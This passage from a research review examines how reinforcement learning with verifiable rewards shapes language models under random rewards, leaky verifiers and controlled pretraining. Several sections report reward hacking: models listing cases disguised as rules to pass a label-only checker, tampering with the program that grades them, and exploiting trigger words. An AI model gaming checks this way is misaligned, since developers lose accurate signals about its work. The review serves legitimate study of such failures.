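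The formula explains why the score would hold steady better than why it would improve. It gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 rollouts are correct. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a theorem showing that a strong model's losses come more from unrewarded correct answers than from rewarded wrong ones. But the average push on correct answers is still zero however strong the model is, so the argument doesn't explain why the score would rise.

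The paper's experiments on other models are more persuasive. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. One unclipped run raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH-500 score from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, before unstable updates ruined the model at around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. When trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model gained early on.

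Random rewards can therefore raise scores outside the Qwen2.5 family. That doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it on MATH-500 in the distilled Llama model's base and teacher models. The distilled model had also already learned from examples of reasoning, so its gain may come from habits it acquired then rather than in pretraining. Chen and colleagues note that the DeepScaleR training problems are not among the sources Qwen lists for its mathematics models. But those sources include NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 competition problems that Wu and colleagues cite as the origin of their AMC and AIME tests. NuminaMath seems likely to overlap with DeepScaleR, which draws on the same competitions.

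Different settings may explain some of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards, but only after 100 steps. Chen and colleagues say their prompt asked for a boxed answer and Shao and colleagues' did not, but Shao and colleagues describe a system prompt that does ask for one. Chen and colleagues also discuss a post by Oertell and others, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. That experiment used different training problems, a learning rate five times smaller, smaller batches and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. No one has varied these settings one at a time on the same model, so the cause of the conflicting results is unknown.

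### Changing the training prompts and the starting habits

Clay and colleagues propose that the training prompts determine the effect of random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 general requests people had sent to a chatbot. With the mathematics problems, the model's scores on MATH and AMC rose and its entropy stayed low. With the general requests, its MATH score barely changed, its AMC score fell, and its entropy jumped at the first training step.

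They repeated the comparison with OLMo 3, a newer model whose scores do not normally rise with random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, a version fine-tuned on example answers kept its abilities for about 400 steps. Its entropy then rose sharply, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed together. With 100 mathematics problems, the damage was mostly confined to mathematics.

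| Test | Before random rewards | After 400 steps on 100 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | about 32% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | about 65% | 62% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | about 79% | 77% |

Entropy fell slightly in this run, so the model became more certain while becoming much less accurate at mathematics. Clay and colleagues think the narrow prompts strengthened whatever the model already favoured, which happened to be good reasoning in Qwen and bad reasoning in OLMo. But a model that solves 86 per cent of GSM8K does not favour wrong answers there. The 100 training problems may have been harder, or training may have reinforced something other than a way of reasoning, such as a style of writing that spoils the final answer. The result also fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' account, which predicts that a strong model should be relatively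 safe.

The two sets of prompts differed in size as well as variety. With 100 problems, the model sees each one many times, and Clay and colleagues say this repetition drives it towards its existing habits. Separating the effect of repetition from that of subject would require training on 100 varied prompts or 10,000 mathematics problems.

Clay and colleagues also changed the model's starting habits directly, before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the solution to one AIME problem, which raised its success rate on that problem from 3.9 to 26.6 per cent. They fine-tuned another copy to avoid the solution, which cut its rate to zero. They then trained both copies and the original on the problem with a right-or-wrong reward. The copy that had learned the solution reached 85.9 per cent, the original reached 10.2 per cent, and the copy that had learned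 to avoid it stayed at zero.

This result matches their film-quotation experiment, but it is only indirect evidence about spurious rewards because the rewards were informative. The obvious next test is to train the same three copies with random rewards. If random rewards strengthen whatever a model favours, the copy that solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts would solve it less often after training, because most of its attempts fail.

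### What this means for other models

All sides accept that random rewards can raise the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at least in some runs, but they disagree about why. Several explanations could be true at once. The model could recall some answers, write code for others and recover from an unsuitable prompt, while clipping strengthens all three behaviors. In each case, the model already had the ability, so a gain by this model on this test is weak evidence that a new reward has taught it anything.

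Llama and OLMo did not gain from random rewards, but their shortcuts may still have changed. If random rewards strengthen a harmful habit, the score falls, as it did for OLMo 3 on mathematics. Writing code was the only habit that Shao and colleagues counted in every model. They found no code in the answers of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and the pretrained OLMo 2, so this count would miss changes in those models' other habits.

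Random rewards also show only what training does when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Under a true reward, a difference in how often a shortcut and the careful method succeed can easily outweigh a small bias in the algorithm. The bias matters most when the two succeed about equally often. In that case, plain gradient ascent already tends to favour recalled answers, and clipping may add to the effect, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

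The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a standard control and repeating experiments on several model families. The conflicting results on clipping suggest also running the control with several random seeds, since the score in a single unclipped run can rise or fall by chance. The control also needs a fair starting score, because a poor prompt can lower that score and make even a meaningless reward look effective.

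## Training with a verifier that accepts a shortcut

A leaky verifier rewards right answers but also accepts some wrong ones. It still gives a useful signal, unlike a random reward, because it rejects most wrong answers. If it accepts everything a shortcut produces, the shortcut's success rate in the two-strategy calculation is 100 per cent, and the careful method can at best match it.

These accepted errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern, because the model can learn to write whatever a faulty check reliably accepts. It cannot learn to cause random mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that these mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards.

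### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles that describe trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model is asked to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that checks only the labels accepts the list, although the list can't classify a new train. GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule by writing a condition that named particular cars.

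Helff and colleagues told the two kinds of answer apart by checking each answer against the original puzzle and a copy in which the trains and cars had new names but the same properties. A rule about red cars works on both, while a list of names fails on the copy. Each model answered 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
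|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

More than 90 per cent of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles, where a real rule is difficult to find and a list still passes the verifier. More reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts, but it also raised the share of the hardest puzzles it solved properly from 8 to 44 per cent.

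Helff and colleagues' counts do not fully support their conclusion that listing cases is specific to models trained with RLVR. They base it on the GPT-4 models and the Ministral family, which never listed cases. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic, which left fewer chances to see a shortcut. OLMo-3 also went through RLVR, and it took no shortcuts at either 7 or 32 billion parameters. The closest comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR in the same setup and took 13 shortcuts. None of these comparisons includes a model from just before reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether the models already took shortcuts by then.

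Helff and colleagues ran two training runs that differed only in the verifier. One used the verifier that checks only labels, and the other used the verifier that renames the trains. Both runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, which had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training. In the label-only run, the two verifiers gave similar scores for about 250 steps. The label-only score then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

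The choice of verifier therefore determined whether the shortcut spread, at least in this pair of runs. The gap was so small at first that the starting model must rarely have listed cases, so the shortcut looks more newly learned than amplified. The model must still have listed cases occasionally, or there would have been nothing to reward.

### Leaks that match an existing habit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of a shortcut depends heavily on what the model already does. They trained models, including the purely pretrained Qwen3-1.7B, to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that accepted any answer that was correct or contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, but when it was "python", the model wrote code-like text followed by an invented result.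 Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly", 0.6 per cent for "python" and 85.6 per cent with a correct verifier.

Writing code without running it helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the random-reward experiments because the model could often predict the output. Here the same style replaced working arithmetic with guesses. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the model used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The models did not exploit a word that earned a false reward only half the time. The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict collapse, which could happen even when that rate was very low.

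Padding an explanation with irrelevant reasons is a less artificial habit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, which made it possible to calculate exactly which features of a request settled the decision. A strict verifier penalised irrelevant features. A leaky one checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise extra ones.

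The starting model, fine-tuned on the task, scored 0.731 out of 1 on the strict measure. Training with the strict verifier raised this to 0.871 on average. Training with the leaky verifier lowered it to 0.667, although the resulting models scored 0.940 on the leaky verifier. The number of features cited per answer fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in one strict run but ended at 7.5 and 8.6 in the leaky runs. Earlier tests had found that only about half of the features models cite are relevant, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the padding, which the strict verifier reduced and the leaky one amplified. Models trained with the leaky verifier did worse than those trained with the strict one in all ten replications, by varying amounts.

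A model can also pick up the habit during fine-tuning, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa (2026) built arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either find the answer or tamper with the program that checked it. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed it, and the tampering resurfaced during reinforcement learning. In Gupta and Joshi's table, tampering took hold in two of six cases with such examples and in two of eight without them.

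### A natural leak that did little harm

These researchers all built the leak themselves, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied one that already existed. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, checks each program with about three tests, so some wrong programs pass. An extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per exercise.

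Zhang trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps. The reward came from either the original tests or the extra tests alone, with five random seeds for each. Zhang then scored all the models with extra tests on 292 held-out programming tasks.

The models trained with the leaky tests scored 0.20 points lower than those trained without them, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. Zhang had said in advance that a gap reliably below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful harm, and this gap qualified. But both versions had improved by only about 2 to 3 points on the unseen MBPP exercises, so there was little improvement for a leak to reduce.

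The leak inflated the reward on the training exercises, where the leaky version earned 8.37 points more than the other. About 15 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share held steady from the first quarter of training to the last. Close inspection of all 2,821 of these programs confirmed only 47.6 per cent as wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected, and programs that failed only because a test used an invalid input.

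The starting model already made these mistakes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from it and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This failure rate was a good predictor of which exercises would produce false rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80). Zhang also sampled the study's three starting models on 11 exercises with persistent leaks. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs before training as afterwards. This suggests that the shortcut came from the starting model and that training left it about as strong.

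It is a little surprising that wrong programs accepted by the verifier did not become more common, because the update sometimes strongly favoured them. In about 12 per cent of the groups with an accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs.

Zhang repeated the study with small DeepSeek and Llama models, and the leaks again appeared where the audit of the starting model predicted. Doubling the training to 800 steps in these two families again produced no detectable growth. The DeepSeek test had enough data to detect a modest rise, but the Llama test would have missed a rise of four points about 63 per cent of the time. In an exploratory analysis, Qwen lost 1.6 points on unseen exercises with leaky tests, but the difference for the DeepSeek models was in the opposite direction. All of the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters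 and wrote short programs, so the null results are weak evidence about larger models or longer tasks.

### When accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that helps explain why a leak can be harmless in one experiment and ruinous in another. They sort answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. For each kind, there is a direction of change in the model's weights that raises its log-probability fastest. Call these directions g for correct answers, h for accepted errors and n for rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, and q is the share of accepted answers that are errors, then q grows exactly when

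(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes errors more likely relative to correct answers. It is negative when learning the task moves the model away from the error. The second term is never negative. It reflects the reward that errors receive, so it increases with their share.

For example, suppose the first term is −0.3 and ‖h − g‖² is 1. Errors then become more common if they make up more than 30 per cent of the accepted answers, and less common if they make up less. Both quantities change as the model learns, so this threshold can change too.

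In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the effect of training depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the share was 10 per cent, correct answers became more common during training. At 30 per cent, they became more common and then less so, and at 50 per cent they declined from the start. The verifier's reward rose in every case.

They then planted a shortcut in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the answers were correct and 30 per cent were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers on test prompts,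 but only 2.2 per cent were correct. GRPO clearly amplified the shortcut, though the model had learned it in fine-tuning.

Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so a developer needs information from outside the verifier to detect the errors. They checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were actually correct and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely. After this, 95.2 per cent of the model's answers were correct.

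### Errors shared across problems

Whether an accepted error grows also depends on how many other problems the verifier accepts it on, as Li, Pandey and Chen showed with their small multiplication model. They derive an approximate threshold from the model's total probability of giving a particular wrong answer, summed over all problems. If the share of that total on problems where the verifier accepts the answer exceeds the model's overall pass rate, training on other problems makes the answer more likely. A smaller share makes it less likely.

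If 70 per cent of a wrong answer's probability falls on problems where the verifier accepts it, the answer becomes more common while the model passes half of its attempts and less common once the model passes 90 per cent. An error can therefore spread early in training and fade later. The threshold reflects only one of several influences of similar size, so it indicates whether the answer will become more or less common but does not predict its final share.

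Where the starting model makes its mistakes affects the outcome. The errors that Li, Pandey and Chen planted fell mostly on problems where the verifier would later accept them. In a control, they planted one wrong answer evenly across all the problems and varied only the problems on which the verifier accepted it. Training suppressed the answer unless the verifier accepted it on every problem.

The threshold does not depend on the verifier's overall error rate, so two repairs that remove the same number of errors can have different effects. In one experiment, the verifier initially accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer left the model 98.7 per cent accurate after training, while removing the problem-specific answers left it 90.9 per cent accurate. With a larger training step, the difference was 38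 points. Penalising movement away from the starting model was no substitute for repairing the verifier. When the verifier accepted each error on only one problem, a strong penalty preserved errors that training would otherwise have suppressed, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this could reconcile the conflicting studies, because each of Zhang's wrong programs passes the tests of one exercise, while tampering with the checker in Khalifa's puzzles works on all of them. They present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the threshold quantities in either setting. Zhang's results also fit the hypothesis imperfectly, because the errors there stayed level instead of fading. It is also unclear whether the hypothesis covers case-listing. The label-only verifier accepts a list on every puzzle, but each list contains different names, whereas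 a shared error in the multiplication model is always the same two digits. That model therefore cannot show whether a shared method spreads the way a shared answer does.

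## Experiments with models whose pretraining is known

Most of the models described so far came from developers who do not publish their pretraining data. When such a model writes code or recalls an answer after reinforcement learning, outsiders cannot tell how often that behaviour appeared in the pretraining data, or whether a better one appeared there at all.

Some researchers avoid this problem by writing or choosing all the pretraining data and training a small model on it from scratch, so they know what the model could have learned before reinforcement learning. They can also change one aspect of pretraining, repeat it, and see whether reinforcement learning produces a different result. These experiments are less realistic because the models have at most 1 billion parameters and most are trained on only one kind of puzzle.

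### The key and the hammer

The most exact of these experiments uses the locked chest described earlier. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote games with 39 kinds of obstacle, each with a default tool that usually removes it, and tested their models on nine of them. Beside each obstacle are its default tool and a second tool, which is always the default for some other obstacle. A hammer is therefore as ordinary as a key, and only the learned link between chests and keys favours the key.

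The hammer works only if the lock has changed. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player has to judge from the number of failures whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed. If a share v of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures of the key, is

v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails in a normal lock. With v at 5 per cent, the formula gives these values.

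| Failures of the key | Chance the lock has changed | Chance the key works next | Chance the hammer works next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

If the player has one attempt left, the hammer becomes the better choice once the chance that the lock has changed exceeds about 44 per cent, which happens after the second failure.

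The program that played the pretraining games did not always make the better choice, because it switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that switching was right. For a rule that changes 5 per cent of the time, it used the hammer in 21 per cent of games after one failure and 57 per cent after two, and the key in the rest. A model that learned these games perfectly would choose each tool in the same proportions. The models had 10.7 million parameters and saw each game once. The game lists the valid actions at every step, so the probability of each action could be calculated without sampling. The pretrained models came very close to the program's proportions, giving the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two.

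GRPO training then rewarded the models for leaving the room within four to seven moves. After one failure, the share on the hammer fell from 22 to 10 per cent. After two, it rose from 56 to 77 per cent. When the rule changes 30 per cent of the time, one failure is enough reason to switch, and the share rose from 67 to 84 per cent. So training strengthened the default action where it was the better choice and weakened it where the evidence favoured switching. The pattern held for two versions of the reward and three group sizes. On new problems, training closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the pretrained model and the best possible player.

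GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so, as in the two-strategy calculation, the direction of the change depends on which action succeeds more often at each point in the game. This is why training did not have the opposite effect, even though the key works in most games and so most rewarded games are ones in which the model used it. The trained models became worse at estimating probabilities, since 77 per cent is much further from the true 57 than 56 is. But the reward depends on getting out of the room, and a player who always takes the better bet gets out more often than one who hedges.

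### When the better action is rare

In those games the pretrained model already used the hammer often. To make the switch rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games with ones from a second program, which kept trying the default until it had failed four times, too late to matter in the reinforcement learning task. This program played all 39 kinds of obstacle, so the general habit of switching early became rare too. The frequency of the switch after two failures in the pretraining games ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. At each of seven levels of rarity, the researchers trained each of ten pretrained models with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, for 210 runs in total.

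When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training also reduced the small probability that the pretrained models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. The models' shortcut was to keep using the key after two failures, when the hammer would have worked more often, and reinforcement learning amplified it even though the verifier was accurate.

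The two-strategy calculation does not predict this decline because it gives the average update, which makes the hammer more likely after two failures, even if only slightly. A real run samples a limited number of attempts, and if almost none of them use the hammer, nearly all the successes that training reinforces come from the key. Updates from earlier in the game may add to the effect, because the key is the better choice after zero or one failure and the same weights control all of these decisions.

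Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 learned it on some. One run never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model apparently learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles, which was to try the other tool when the default fails. The researchers suggest that this happens because every obstacle in their games has the same structure, though they have not looked inside the models to check.

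### Counting successful groups

Runs with the same settings could have opposite outcomes, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could estimate the odds in advance from the pretrained model. They call a group of attempts successful if at least one attempt in it switches to the other tool and wins. Each group's probability of success follows the pass@k formula, with the group size as k. Adding these probabilities over every group in a run gives the expected number of successful groups.

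A run had about an even chance of learning the switch when it was expected to have 35 successful groups, about a one-in-ten chance with 10, and about a nine-in-ten chance with 80. The total number of winning attempts predicted this less well, because a second winner in the same group adds little. To illustrate the difference, suppose that a run has 102,400 attempts, 5 per cent of the locks have changed, and one attempt in 100 at a changed lock switches and wins. The last column uses the researchers' fitted curve.

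| Group size | Problems | Winning switches expected | Successful groups expected | Chance of learning the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 51 | 50 | 69% |
| 64 | 1,600 | 51 | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 400 | 51 | 18 | 23% |

In the actual experiments, with the switch at its most frequent level, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4, 9 of 10 with groups of 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The total number of attempts was the same for every group size. A larger group is more likely to contain a success on a hard problem, but when the number of attempts is fixed, larger groups leave fewer problems to learn from.

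The count also suggests that whether a behaviour is too rare to learn may depend on the amount of training. With the original number of attempts, no run learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many attempts. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but the researchers fitted it to 400 runs that seem to include these 20, so the match is weaker evidence than an advance prediction would be. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that half the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original number of attempts.

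Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, one pass through 400 problems taught the switch in 1 of 10 runs, while eight passes taught it in all 10. With the number of groups held fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems more often raised success further than the count implied. The model learned the switch in 6 of 10 runs when it saw each problem once, and in all 10 when it saw each problem 32 or 64 times. The count underestimates the effect of repetition because it uses the pretrained model's success rate, which rises as the model practises. After 100 steps with each problem seen eight times, the chance of a winning switch had also risen 2.5-fold on separate problems, so the models had not simply memorised the repeated ones. Without repetition, that chance had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value.

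Clay and colleagues suggested that repeating a few problems under random rewards drives a model towards its existing habits. In the puzzle games, where the reward was accurate, repetition instead helped a rare action displace the existing habit. Restarting from the pretrained model was harmful because it discarded the run's progress. When the researchers split the same budget into one, two, four or eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded in 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of ten cases, respectively.

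The researchers repeated seven of these tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original settings. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of winning attempts or of distinct problems solved. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser raised the threshold to two to three times as many successful groups. A strong penalty for leaving the starting model, or dividing by the standard deviation as standard GRPO does, raised it to about one and a half times as many. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 and 85 million parameters, but a curve fitted to the other settings failed to predict results for a model size or a lower learning rate left out of the fit. The figure of 35 is therefore specific to these games and this recipe.

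### One style takes over

The puzzle models had a clearly better action to learn, but in *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied a choice between several ways of solving school mathematics, where the best option was less clear. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text and on up to three sets of worked problems, each written in a recognisable style. TinyGSM solves a problem with a Python function, OpenMathInstruct1 with code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 with an explanation in words that ends in a boxed answer. The verifier ran any code that a model wrote in these formats, so a model could actually solve problems by writing code.

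The researchers mostly used PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a GSM8K problem. Within one pass through the training problems, the 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets was writing almost everything in the TinyGSM style. Most of the gain in accuracy came during the same period, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model kept some solutions in words, with about the same single-attempt accuracy and no loss in pass@64.

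Reinforcement learning usually moved a model to the style in which it was most accurate after pretraining, as the two-strategy calculation would suggest, even if another style was more common. One pretrained model used OpenMathInstruct1 for 62 per cent of its solutions and TinyGSM for 28 per cent, and reinforcement learning still moved it to TinyGSM. But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, reinforcement learning moved the model to that style, although its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start and its mix of styles was similar. This model ended up less accurate than the other one, and its accuracy declined further late in training. With GRPO, its accuracy collapsed and did not recover. A correct verifier therefore doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning keeps the more accurate of two styles.

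Unlike the smaller model, which had the same pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model shifted to solutions in words. At the start, these were its rarest kind and were less accurate than its TinyGSM solutions. It ended with a higher score than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues think that a larger model is better able to answer in words, while a small one depends on simple code. If so, the style a model ends up using depends on how much each style can improve as well as on its starting accuracy. This resembles the race between bluffing and honest attempts that Bottman and Oblomkov described.

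Expert iteration produced a much weaker preference. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. In each later round, they sampled from the latest model but again fine-tuned the original. Three rounds shifted the model only slightly towards TinyGSM. This method is close to the ideal filter described earlier, which removes wrong answers without changing the proportions among the right ones. PPO and GRPO update the model continually, so an early preference can reinforce itself.

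The takeover of one style accounted for only part of the improvement. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had no other style to choose, but its accuracy still rose with PPO. Its programs also followed the dataset's conventions more closely, for example by copying the question into the opening comment. Training the 1-billion-parameter models on GSM8K raised their scores on the harder MATH-500 by 4 to 10 points, depending on the pretraining mix, but did little to improve their one-attempt accuracy on recent AIME problems.

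### Choosing a strategy for each problem

While a single style could serve every problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a model two kinds of problem that need different strategies. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose pretraining details are not public, so they controlled only the fine-tuning. To make pretrained habits less useful, they invented an arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10 and have scrambled names, such as "e7" for 5.

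In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of steps to a known number. In an inversion problem, it is given the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which is easy for evaluation, but for inversion the model has to carry an unknown through every step and solve an equation at the end. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from last to first, which is easy for inversion and awkward for evaluation.

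Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five steps. One was trained on only forward reasoning, one on only backward reasoning, and one on both, assigned to problems at random. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on problems of that length.

| Strategies in the fine-tuning examples | Evaluation, before and after GRPO | Inversion, before and after GRPO |
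|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model with both strategies learned which one to use on each problem, mostly within about 40 training steps. It also became better at carrying out each strategy, but more slowly. The models with one strategy improved only on problems that suited it. The forward-only model did not learn to work backwards during reinforcement learning, even though doing so would have earned far more reward on half of its training problems.

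This kind of selection can look like amplification if one counts only how often a strategy appears. When the researchers made evaluation problems 90 per cent of the training set, forward reasoning rose from about half of the solutions to about 90 per cent. But the model still solved nearly all the inversion problems by using backward reasoning on them. Its choice of strategy had come to depend more on the problem, whereas an amplified shortcut would appear whether or not it suited the problem.

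Studies of full-sized models often report counts of this kind, such as the share of answers that contain code or a phrase like "let's verify". A rise in such a count is ambiguous until someone breaks it down by kind of problem. For example, the early rise in code when Qwen2.5-Math-7B is trained with true rewards could mean that the model uses code more often regardless of the problem, or that it has become better at using code where it helps.

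The difference between the two studies probably comes from their training problems. If one method does best on nearly all of them, a model gains little from keeping the others, and they fade. A model can therefore lose a useful method if the training set happens to contain few problems that need it.

### Going beyond what the pretrained model could do

The experiments so far concern choices among behaviours the model already had. The disputes over pass@k are about whether RL can add new ones, a question that is easier to answer when pretraining is controlled. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated word problems and measured the difficulty of each by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations.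 They counted an attempt as correct only if every intermediate step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate the scores.

On problems of lengths seen in pretraining, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, which is the usual sharpening result. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, longer than any in pretraining, it could raise pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent (apparently percentage points). The most reliable gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities only on tasks that pretraining covered lightly, and only if the training problems are neither already solved nor out of reach. They suggest training on problems that a model fails on a single attempt but solves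 within many.

A plausible reason for both limits is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining data from a setting is needed for a model to transfer its skills there. Their problems used the same arithmetic in stories with different settings, such as zoos or schools. Pretraining covered one setting fully, with up to 20 operations, but included only two-operation problems from another. GRPO then trained on both settings equally. When the two-operation problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to the second setting. At 1 per cent, it learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

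The 1 per cent threshold is not directly comparable with the 1 in 232 from the puzzle games, because it is a share of the pretraining data, while 1 in 232 is how often the right action appeared at one kind of decision. Extra training can also make up for rarity, as it did in the puzzle games. The failure at 0.1 per cent came from a fixed set of 200,000 training samples, so a longer run might have succeeded.

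They also tested whether the reward could discourage wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, by comparing an answer-only reward with rewards that also depended on how many steps were correct. The rewards that checked steps raised accuracy on one attempt by 4 to 5 per cent on the longest problems and reduced errors in the structure of the solutions. The program could check each step because it had generated the problem, but a verifier for ordinary mathematics usually cannot check steps.

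### Building new steps from old ones

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the strongest evidence that RL training can produce steps missing from pretraining. They used a made-up language in which each letter can expand into certain strings. For example, "q" can become "nd", "s" can become "iq" and "a" can become "qs". Reversing these rules contracts "ndiq" to "qiq", then to "qs" and finally to "a". They pretrained a model on long random chains of single steps in both directions, then used GRPO to reward it for contracting long strings to the right letter.

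They limited each answer to 256 tokens, too few for even the shortest series of single steps on harder problems. The model could solve those problems only by compressing several steps into one. In the example, it could contract "nd" and "iq" at the same time, or go straight from "qiq" to "a". Because the rules are known, the researchers could classify every step as ordinary, compressed but valid, or invalid.

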